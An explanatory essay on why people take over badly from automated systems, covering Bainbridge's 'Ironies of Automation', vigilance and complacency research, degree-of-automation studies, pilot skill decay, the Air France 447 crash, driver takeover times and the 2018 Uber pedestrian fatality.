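# The out-of-the-loop problem: why people take over badly from automated systems

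## Bainbridge's argument: automation leaves people the hardest part of the job

The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who supervise an automated system tend to perform badly when it fails and they have to take over. Much of the early research came from process plants and cockpits, but the problem now also applies to drivers of partly automated cars and people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little guidance. The classic statement of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. The paper deals mainly with industrial processes, such as those in chemical works.

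Suppose an operator in a chemical plant has spent months watching an automatic controller hold a reactor at its set temperature. Then the controller fails and the temperature starts to climb. The operator opens the cooling valve too far by hand, and the temperature drops below target. The operator then closes the valve too much, and soon the reactor is swinging between too hot and too cold. By now the operator cannot tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from the attempts to correct it.

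Before the failure, this operator was *out of the loop*, supervising an automated task without taking part in it and therefore less able to take it over. The *takeover* is the moment when a person resumes a task that automation had been doing. It can go wrong for several reasons, which develop over very different lengths of time.

The operator may have missed the first signs of trouble. Within minutes of starting a watch, people begin to detect fewer of the rare signals they are looking for, which is known as the *vigilance decrement*. *Complacency*, which usually takes much longer to develop, means checking automation less than its real failure rate warrants. It typically follows a long reliable run and can affect someone who is wide awake. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated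 one for people's attention. *Automation bias* means following an automated aid's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. It needs no time to develop and can result from a single alarm failing to sound.

*Situation awareness* has three levels: perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Our operator might read the temperature correctly (the first level) without realising that the cooling has failed (the second) or how soon the reactor will pass its safe limit (the third). In *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley (2018) attributes the loss of situation awareness to problems of monitoring and trust, changes in the feedback that reaches the operator, and the passive way people take in information when they only watch. Operators can lose awareness during a shift, whereas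 *skill decay*, the loss of a learned ability through lack of practice, takes months. An operator who fully understands the fault may still make the reactor's temperature swing because they have lost the practised skill of judging how far to turn the valve.

### The premises

Bainbridge wrote in the aftermath of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Strauch (2017), a retired US accident investigator, writes in his tribute, *Still Unresolved After All These Years*, that managers, designers and regulators called for removing human operators because operator errors were found to have helped cause the accident. Bainbridge answered that designers who try to remove the operator remove only the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, an arbitrary collection that nobody designed as a job and that amounts to watching the automation and taking over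 when it fails. She added that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating trouble, but she had no figures because people who had collected them were reluctant to publish.

Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with as few actions as possible, while a beginner makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the fine judgement of how large a correction to make and when. An expert who has only watched for a long time may therefore perform like a beginner, waiting to see what each action does instead of knowing in advance. Operators also take over when something is already wrong with the process, so the task requires more skill than usual.

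Bainbridge gave no rate for this loss, but later research does. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports, found that people lost half of their gains from initial training after about 6.5 months without use when measured by accuracy, 13 months when measured by speed, and 11 months on mixed measures. These averages probably fit a newly trained operator better than a veteran of manual control, because they concern gains from initial training. The rate may also depend on the type and complexity of the task.

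When a fault is unfamiliar, the operator needs more than manual skill and has to work out a new strategy from knowledge of how the process behaves. Bainbridge argued that people develop this knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. People who learn it in a classroom without practical exercises will understand little of it and remember less. Even those who once knew it well have trouble recalling what they seldom use.

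A takeover also depends on a current mental picture of the process. A manual operator's picture consists more of predictions and decisions already made, such as that a tank will be full in ten minutes or that a valve can wait, than of a list of readings. This picture takes time to build. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic controller doesn't have that time and must act on minimal information. Endsley and Esin Kiris later examined this disadvantage in an experiment.

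Bainbridge relied on research by the psychologist Norman Mackworth for her claim that people cannot watch for rare events for long. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more of the submarines' radar blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to study the problem, and he devised a simulated radar display called the Clock Test. According to the US National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session. In many later experiments the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this work, Klein and Feltmate (2025) note that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or abolished the decline,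 but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Bainbridge went further than the data support when she called it impossible for even a highly motivated person to keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour where very little happens. In results from three laboratories that Klein and Feltmate reproduce, watchers detected between two thirds and 85 per cent of signals at first and still detected between half and three quarters after 80 minutes or more. But those signals came about 30 times an hour, and the National Academies report that people detect a smaller share of signals as signals become rarer, so a controller failure that happens once a year should be harder to detect than any of the laboratory signals. Evidence on complex displays is mixed. One experimenter found that when people watched three displays at once, the decline began earlier, at the first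 signal. Others gave people between 6 and 36 sources to watch for several hours and found little or no decline, although overall performance was far from perfect.

Researchers also disagree about what declines as people keep watch. Watchers may lose some of their ability to tell a signal from the background, become less willing to report a signal they are unsure about, or stop paying attention for stretches. Klein and Feltmate think that all three can occur, and they urge caution in applying laboratory results to real work. Bainbridge's argument does not depend on which explanation is right, because someone who catches three quarters of the faults is not reliable enough for a plant where every fault must be caught.

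Bainbridge also concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task," for reasons that would apply even to an operator who never tired. The owners of a plant install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If engineers can fully specify the decisions, a computer makes them faster than a person can, taking more variables into account and applying more exact criteria, so nobody can confirm in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge, at a more general level, whether its decisions look acceptable. If the computer is there because human judgement is not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for rejecting a decision that looks wrong.

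How hard it is to monitor an automated system depends on what the operator has to check. An operator who couldn't calculate the best valve settings can still see a temperature cross a limit, because judging a result is often easier than producing it. But this kind of check is less useful in the failures Bainbridge describes, because a good controller compensates for a developing fault. It keeps the temperature on target by cooling harder and harder, so the readings look normal until it has no cooling left to add. The operator then has to take over the process at its worst, with no earlier warning signs to reason from.

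### Why better automation may need more training

These premises led Bainbridge to conclude that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators. Bainbridge called this "perhaps" the final irony. In an unreliable plant, frequent alarms give operators daily practice in controlling the process and thinking about it. As alarms become rarer, operators lose that practice, and if the remaining failures still require a person, formal training has to teach everything the work used to teach.

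She also reported a concern that the first generation of automated plants was supervised by former manual operators, who had learned the process by running it, and that their successors would lack this experience. A good safety record in a plant's early years is therefore weak evidence about its later years, when those supervisors will have retired. In *From Here to Autonomy*, Endsley (2017) restated the general point as the "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less aware its operators will be of the situation and the less likely they are to be able to take over when needed.

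### Where the argument does not apply

Bainbridge thought that only some automated processes face this problem. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down without a human takeover. If operators can safely leave a process for several minutes, they have time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. Other failures develop within a few seconds and without warning, as they can in a pressurised water reactor, and even a fully engaged operator would be useless there. These processes need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She wrote that nobody should build such a process if engineers cannot provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

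Her argument therefore applies most strongly between these extremes. It applies to processes that people cannot simply stop, such as flying an aircraft, and to failures that leave them time to act but not the quarter of an hour they need to fully understand the situation.

The studies Bainbridge cited also show that staying in manual control is not always better. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single variable better by hand, but an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit simulator. She inferred that automatic help is most useful when the workload is high. In another study, pilots reported that with the autopilot on, they planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think.

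Experiments on noticing failures have similarly mixed results. Strauch cites work by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better while controlling a system by hand than while monitoring an automated one. Ephrath and Curry (1977) found the reverse with pilots on a landing approach, who noticed a failure significantly faster in an axis of flight they were monitoring than in one they were steering. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, pilots noticed ice building up slightly sooner when flying by hand, but did not notice an engine failure any sooner. Some of the late detections happened in manual flight, apparently because pilots had been correcting for the problem without realising it, much as an automatic controller would. Being in control therefore does not guarantee awareness, though it helps when the task leaves attention to spare. These experiments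 do not test the premise about skill, because comparing two ways of flying the same scenario cannot show what pilots lose over months.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy for lost skill is to let operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to the people who have it, and of how unpleasant a job is when it is both very boring and very responsible.

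Where operators cannot control the process by hand, they need a simulator. A primitive one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic, expensive one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training for emergencies should teach general strategies for solving problems. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow written procedures and then relied on them to think for themselves in situations the procedures didn't cover. Such practice is still far from routine in the industry she wrote about. *What should I do now?*, a pair of field studies with 24 and 45 participants, reports promising results from short refresher courses, but notes that the chemical industry has no standard for them comparable to those in aviation and shipping.

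Alarms deal with the limits of vigilance, since a sound reaches an operator who has stopped looking, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm itself is broken. Bainbridge accepted that a plant might need alarms on its alarms, but warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. She also rejected making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Artificial failures may be better used in training. The National Academies cite several experiments in which people who had practised with frequent signals later detected more of them, even when signals had become rare.

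None of these measures restores the mental picture of the process, and alarms may alert the operator too late. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" instead of degrading gently, and to watch for unusual changes in the process that their own corrections might hide. For decisions that the operator must check, she proposed that the computer use methods and criteria, and work at a speed, that a person can follow. An operator who disagrees can then trace the reasoning back to where the disagreement starts. She admitted that this may not be the most efficient way to run the process, so the owner may give up some of the performance that justified using the computer.

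## Losing track of the situation: what the experiments show

Bainbridge argued, without an experiment to show it, that an operator who suddenly takes over lacks a working picture of the process. Endsley and Kiris ran an experiment in 1995. They gave students a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach decisions, and varied how much control the students kept. When the expert system failed, they timed the decisions the students had to make without it and measured their situation awareness. Decisions after the failure took longer where awareness was low. How much awareness the students lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris judged that the shift from active to passive processing, more than poor monitoring or changed feedback, was "most likely responsible".

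Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe the passive role as watching what another controller does and agreeing or disagreeing with it. The person still has to scan the displays and follow what the controller is doing, but no longer plans, chooses or carries out the actions. Someone who plans a route has to compare the alternatives, and remembers that the northern road was shorter but had a closed bridge. Approving a recommended route only requires seeing nothing wrong with it. If the system then fails, the planner already has a second-best route in mind, while the approver has to start working one out. Consistent with this, Slamecka and Graf (1978) showed that people remember words they have produced themselves better than words they have only read.

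### Which part of the task to keep

If passivity makes people lose track of the situation, it should matter which parts of the task the machine takes over. Kaber and Endsley divided control into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They assigned each function to the person, the computer or both, in ten combinations that ranged from manual control to full automation.

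Thirty university students tried these in a simulation in which coloured boxes drifted towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. The students earned rewards for clearing boxes and were penalised for those that reached the centre. There were too many boxes to clear, so they needed a strategy. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the students had to take full manual control three times, for a minute each, at random moments. In the other two, the simulation froze three times while they answered questions about what was on the display, what it meant and what would happen next.

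The students got through the most boxes when they decided what to do and the computer only helped carry it out. But *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment, reports that students recovered worse from automation failures when the computer had been carrying out the actions for them. Their awareness was higher, and their workload lower, when the computer chose what to do.

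This result doesn't fit well with the passive-processing account, on which awareness should suffer most when people stop choosing. Perhaps choosing among the boxes was so demanding that students had more attention for the display when they didn't have to do it. In any case, awareness and recovery are separate, and a design that helps one can harm the other.

### Looking elsewhere

People can also lose track of an automated task because they are busy with something else. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed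 either low or high for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. The constant group included people whose automation was always poor, so predictability, as well as high reliability, may make people less watchful. When monitoring was their only task, however, people caught the failures very efficiently with either kind of automation, so the failures were not hard to see. The vigilance decrement is also an unlikely explanation, since half an hour is long enough for it to have set in when people were only monitoring.

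Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed such work in 2010. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. This limits Bainbridge's main remedy, regular manual practice, which may preserve an operator's skill without making the operator check the automation more often.

Complacency probably does not explain the slow decisions in the navigation experiment, because the students had no second task to distract them. Endsley and Kiris's explanation therefore remains plausible for their own result, though they inferred passive processing from the pattern of results rather than observing it directly.

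### The lumberjack effect

Experiments that compare different amounts of automation often disagree, and many of them are small. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis to try to get a clearer answer, as they describe in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). They expected more automation to improve performance while the automation worked and to worsen performance when it failed. They called this trade-off the *lumberjack effect*, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls.

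The "DOA" in their title stands for *degree of automation*, or how much of a task the machine does. Automation in a chemical plant might alert the operator to a rising temperature, diagnose a cooling failure, choose which valve to open, or open it. The degree rises as the machine takes on later stages of this sequence. It also rises when the machine does more within one stage, for instance by recommending a single valve instead of listing three.

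The experiments measured too many different things for a simple average, so the researchers used rank orders and *Kendall's tau*. For each experiment, they compared every pair of conditions to see whether the one with more automation had the better result. Tau is the number of pairs where it did minus the number where it had the worse result, divided by the total number of pairs, with a correction for ties. It is +1 if performance always rises with automation and −1 if it always falls. An experiment with three conditions has three pairs, so if more automation had the better result in two and the worse result in one, tau is +.33. The researchers then averaged tau across the experiments.

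| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.509 |
| Performance after return to manual control | 9 | −.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 |

All three averages are statistically significant, although the one for situation awareness only barely is. Tau measures how consistently two rankings line up, so −.337 does not mean that performance fell by a third. The results also varied between experiments. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the eleven, showed no relation to it in four, and rose in two, including the one with the drifting boxes.

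The method may understate the effect because the researchers treated two conditions as tied whenever the difference between them was not statistically significant. A small experiment could therefore count as evidence of no relationship because it had too few participants to detect one.

They also reported that the costs seemed to grow sharply when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions, for example from identifying a cooling failure to recommending which valve to open. In the six experiments that crossed this threshold, the average tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 after a return to manual control. Their explanation, much like Endsley and Kiris's, was that people who choose actions for themselves keep a better grasp of the situation. They recommended that designers who worry about takeovers keep people involved in choosing actions and carrying them out.

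There is less evidence for the threshold than these figures suggest. Only two of the six experiments measured a return to manual control, with taus of −.82 and −1, and both came from Manzey's own research group. The researchers also found the threshold by searching the results for patterns rather than by setting out to test it. The hypothesis is reasonable, and advice based on it may well be good, but two experiments cannot establish where the threshold is.

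The broader trade-off has better support. In the meta-analysis, more automation tended to bring both more benefits and more drawbacks. There was no sign that an intermediate degree of automation would bring the benefits without the drawbacks, an idea that Endsley and Kiris's results had encouraged.

### Do professionals show the same effect?

Most of this evidence comes from students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. One gave military personnel tasks outside their expertise, and another gave active-duty personnel a futuristic task that only partly overlapped with what they knew. The other two tested air traffic controllers and airline pilots on tasks close to their real work. Jamieson and Skraaning, who had spent years running realistic simulator studies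 of process control, found little sign of the trade-off in these four experiments. They argued that results from tasks a student can learn in a few hours should not guide the design of a nuclear control room.

Their criticism of the evidence is fair, but the four experiments do not show that professionals are immune. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured a return to manual control. Its tau was zero, which under the scoring rule means only that the difference was not significant. The 20 controllers tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid, though the difference could easily have arisen by chance. The two military experiments were even smaller, with six participants in one and three per condition in the other.

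In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning studied eight licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces an entire control room. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system, sometimes by hand and sometimes with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. During the tests a valve failed to close. The crews handled this fault about equally well at every degree of automation, and their workload did not change. Their situation awareness increased with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

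Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which is about what happens when the aid itself breaks down or gives wrong advice. Their most important objection was that the crews never faced such a failure. A valve in the plant stuck, but the procedure system, whose degree of automation the experiment varied, kept working throughout. More help from a working aid might well make a stuck valve easier to deal with.

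Some on Wickens's side of the argument don't accept this objection, because many real failures of automation look much like the stuck valve to the operator. But the distinction matters for takeovers, because a crew with a faulty valve and a working procedure system still has the system's help, while Bainbridge's operator has lost the controller and has to do its job.

Jamieson and Skraaning appear to have changed how they classified this result. Their 2018 article listed what seems to be the same experiment as showing no effect on routine performance, and entered nothing under return to manual control. By 2020 they treated the crews' handling of the valve as performance under failure, and said the experiment had no measure of routine performance. Without that measure, nobody can tell whether the crews gave up anything in exchange for better routine performance.

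The finding on situation awareness is also open to doubt. The crews rated how important various plant readings were. As Wickens and colleagues observe, an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley's freeze method tests knowledge of the system's current state, which someone taking over needs to know. The crews also gave their ratings at the end of each scenario, when they may already have worked out what had gone wrong.

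Wickens and colleagues had two further complaints. The crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning discounted these ratings because performance had not declined to match. Such ratings cannot show that performance got worse, yet they are hard to dismiss when the other measures were not designed to detect the effect. Eight crews are also too few to establish that no difference exists. The order of events may have obscured the results further, because every scenario involved a valve fault and a crew that had met one would probably be looking for another.

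Investigators often blame accidents on a loss of situation awareness, so experienced professionals clearly can lose track of an automated system. But investigators seldom write up the flights and shifts on which a takeover went well, so accident reports cannot settle the dispute over whether a higher degree of automation makes a bad takeover more likely.

The lumberjack effect is therefore reasonably well supported for novices on fairly simple tasks, but largely untested for professionals when their automation fails. Wickens and colleagues call its application to real work "an open issue". Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the model has little to offer designers of complex systems, but this conclusion is no better supported, because it relies heavily on an experiment in which the automation did not fail.

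### Problems with the concepts

Even if professionals do show the effect, designers may have trouble using it, because real automation cannot always be ranked from less to more. An airliner's autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle can each be on or off independently. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration which found that several airlines had written policies around fixed levels of automation and then dropped them, because the combinations pilots used did not fall into a single order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone had found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. The meta-analysis also had no way to rank a system that does a great deal of the analysis against one that does a little of the choosing.

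By 2024 the argument had shifted to what counts as a failure of automation, on which the two sides disagreed less. In most experiments the automation fails at random moments, so participants can learn only how often it fails. Professionals often also learn when it fails. An operator who knows that a controller performs poorly during start-ups can watch it closely then and relax at other times. The laboratory results may therefore exaggerate how unprepared such an operator would be for a failure.

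The experiments could also understate the problem. Automation in an experiment usually stops or misses something, whereas a real system may hide a fault by compensating for it, or continue without warning in conditions its designers never considered. These failures can be much harder to notice, and knowing the system's usual weaknesses doesn't help with a failure nobody has seen before.

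## Lost skill and too little time: evidence from pilots and drivers

The experiments in which people lost track of an automated task were too short for their skills to decay. Airline pilots are a better group to study for this, because they learn to fly by hand and then spend years supervising systems that fly for them.

### What pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, about three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows a stored route from point to point. They flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (breaking off a landing and climbing away) with different systems switched off. A copilot working for the researchers carried out orders but gave no advice.

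All 16 pilots had trained to fly without an autopilot or a flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer. Only two still practised this even occasionally, but most of the group's flying was sound. On the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from 5 of 48 assigned altitudes when flying by hand and 1 of 48 when the autopilot was flying, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had more trouble with the missed approach, which happens quickly. In the worse of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots.

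They did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer. Only one pilot completed all three phases without a significant error. Nearly all of them could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but the pilots lost their place in the procedure. Four failed to start a descent that they had just read aloud from the chart, and three went below the minimum altitude for the approach. Seven missed or misjudged the point where they should have broken off the landing.

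Casner and colleagues also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and then made some instruments fail. The pilots almost always remarked that something was wrong, but they were worse at working out what it was. When the altimeter was faulty, five pilots never compared it with the working altimeters elsewhere in the cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots set it off at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

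Casner and colleagues point to a 1971 experiment to explain why hand-flying survived better than thinking. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of where they were. Thoroughly learned hand-eye skills seem to last, whereas cognitive skills need frequent practice however well people once knew them.

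Supervising the automation could provide that practice, since a pilot who checks each of the computer's turns against the chart is still navigating. Roughly every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of .56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (.76). This fits the idea that pilots keep the skill by following along, but people who are easily distracted might make more errors anyway. The study also had only 16 volunteers, and because it tested them only once, it could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. The 1971 experiment is stronger evidence of decay because it tested the same pilots before and after.

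Hand-flying skills may also have declined more than these results suggest, because Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, used the tighter limits of a licensing test. They compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains averaged 15,000 flying hours but only 3.4 landings in the previous month, while the first officers averaged 3,400 hours and 16.6 landings. Seven captains and two first officers exceeded the limits on a hand-flown approach. The airline rostered nearly all of the pilots for the test, which avoided a sample of volunteers confident in their flying. But the captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft.

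Haslbeck and Hoermann addressed part of this problem in *Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots. They divided the pilots into four groups so that they could compare captains with first officers and long-haul with short-haul pilots separately. Long-haul pilots flew the manual approach less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice was a better predictor of accuracy than time since flight school, total flying hours or hours on the aircraft type.

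The two sets of findings are compatible, because a pilot can stay within 300 feet of an assigned altitude and still follow a landing beam less precisely than before. Bainbridge expected both fine control and rarely used knowledge to fade, and the pilots in Casner's simulator made their most serious errors in tasks that depend on such knowledge.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's accident investigation agency, reconstructed the flight's last minutes in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

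The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes before the trouble started, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The aircraft was at 35,000 feet, at night, near storm clouds. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and their readings no longer matched. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode called alternate law, in which the computers no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose.

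The copilot who was flying took control and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft began to climb steeply. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other copilot said that they had lost the speeds. He later noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. The flying copilot lowered the nose a little, but not enough to stop the climb. After 46 seconds the stall warning began to sound continuously, and it lasted 54 seconds. The flying copilot applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was already falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected.

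The copilots had much less time than that to save the aircraft easily. In under a minute, it left the range of speeds and altitudes in which it could fly normally. After about two minutes, according to the BEA, only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation well might have recovered control.

The copilots do not seem to have been complacent before the takeover. They had discussed the weather, warned the cabin crew to expect turbulence, and changed course about two minutes earlier, probably to avoid storms on the radar. They lost situation awareness after the takeover. They noticed very quickly that the airspeed readings had gone, but never understood that the aircraft was stalling. Neither mentioned the stall warning. The BEA thought the copilot who was flying may have believed that the aircraft was going too fast, which would explain why he later cut the thrust and tried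 to extend the speedbrakes.

The copilots had never learned some of the skills they needed. Neither had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, where a small change in the angle of the wing is enough to set off the stall warning. They had practised stalls in a simulator at about 10,000 feet, knowing that the warning was coming. Both had also done an exercise on unreliable airspeed in the months before the accident, but it included none of the failure messages that filled the screen that night.

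The instruments made the situation harder to understand. The crew received no message that the airspeed measurements disagreed. The flight director disappeared and came back several times, and it sometimes directed the pilot to raise the nose. The computers rejected the measurements that triggered the stall warning whenever the recorded airspeed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the flying copilot correctly lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose back up.

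Skill decay may have contributed. An internal Air France safety review found that some long-haul pilots had poor flying skills. But nobody had measured how well these two copilots once flew by hand, so the accident does not show whether they had lost the skill or had never been taught it. The BEA also examined earlier flights that had lost their airspeed readings in cruise. Those crews had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre either, and most of those who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. However, their aircraft did not stray far from their flight paths, so the way the Air France 447 crew handled the controls made a difference. The BEA recommended that European regulators make regular practice in manual handling and stall recovery compulsory, including at high altitude.

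### How long a driver needs

The Air France copilots had most of a minute before their aircraft left its normal limits. A driver often has only a few seconds, and a car at 120 km/h travels about 33 metres every second.

What a driver is likely to be doing in those seconds depends on the kind of automation. The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and step in without being asked. At Level 3, the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request. A Level 2 driver may therefore get no warning, but one who follows the rules will already be watching the road. A Level 3 driver may be reading when the request comes.

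*Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control* (Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, 2017) found that drivers needed another 15 to 25 seconds after physically taking over from a Level 3 system before they were driving normally again. The study put 20 people in a large moving simulator at the University of Iowa for two half-hour drives, during which they answered trivia questions on a tablet, with a $15 bonus for a high score. The car gave 5 or 10 seconds' warning when it could not handle roadworks, missing lane markings, a sharp bend or a slow vehicle, and 30 seconds' warning before a planned motorway exit. The researchers measured recovery by tracking steering, lane position, speed and gaze in five-second blocks.

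This is far longer than the two or three seconds often given as "takeover time", because the studies time different things. The table below compares Schwarz and colleagues' results with several earlier ones that they review.

| What the researchers timed | Time | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average response to an urgent alert, on a test track | 2.1 to 2.3 seconds | 70 to 77 metres |
| Average response to an alert that grew more urgent in stages, on the same track | 17 seconds | about 570 metres |
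| From physical takeover to normal driving, in the Iowa simulator | 15 to 25 seconds | 500 to 830 metres |
| Until the driver had completely stabilised the car, in an earlier study | up to 40 seconds | about 1.3 kilometres |

The test-track results show that takeover time is not a fixed human limit. The staged alert came with a countdown, and people appear to have used the time it gave them. In another simulator study, drivers could take over within a couple of seconds whether the warning came five or seven seconds before an obstacle. With five seconds, though, they braked more often and had less time to check their blind spots, so drivers can respond quickly to a late warning and still take over badly.

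Suppose a car gives ten seconds' warning of roadworks and the driver takes the wheel after two. The driver reaches the roadworks eight seconds later, well short of the 15 to 25 seconds that the Iowa drivers needed to settle down. The driver may still have control of the car, and can gain time by slowing down, but has to deal with the hazard while their driving is at its worst. Averages also understate the problem, because a warning that suits the average driver comes too late for many slower ones. And the car in Iowa always warned drivers when they needed to take over, whereas a Level 2 car may not.

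### When the supervisor is not watching

The safety of Level 2 automation depends on somebody watching. Uber relied on the same assumption when it tested self-driving cars on public roads with a paid operator in the driver's seat. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), shows how little time the operator would have had even if she had been attentive.

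The car was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) when its sensors detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it ignored her previous positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to then delay emergency braking for a second, partly to avoid braking for false alarms and partly to let the operator take over. It had also programmed the car not to brake hard just to soften a crash it could no longer avoid.

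The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and she looked down again about six seconds before the impact. She looked up with about one second left and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have seen the pedestrian when the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds before impact, and could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds.

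The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and described it as a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber's test cars had covered the route about 50,000 times, so operators had plenty of opportunity to become complacent. Uber had also made it easier for an operator to stop watching by cutting the crew from two to one and rarely reviewing recordings from the camera that faced the operator. It had switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. But people also use their phones in cars they are driving themselves, and we can't tell from a single crash how much of the distraction was due to automation.

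Comparisons of the same kind of driving with and without automation are more informative. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants in total. About half of the studies took place on real roads. Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do things unrelated to driving when Level 2 automation was on. Mental workload did not differ significantly between Level 2 and manual driving.

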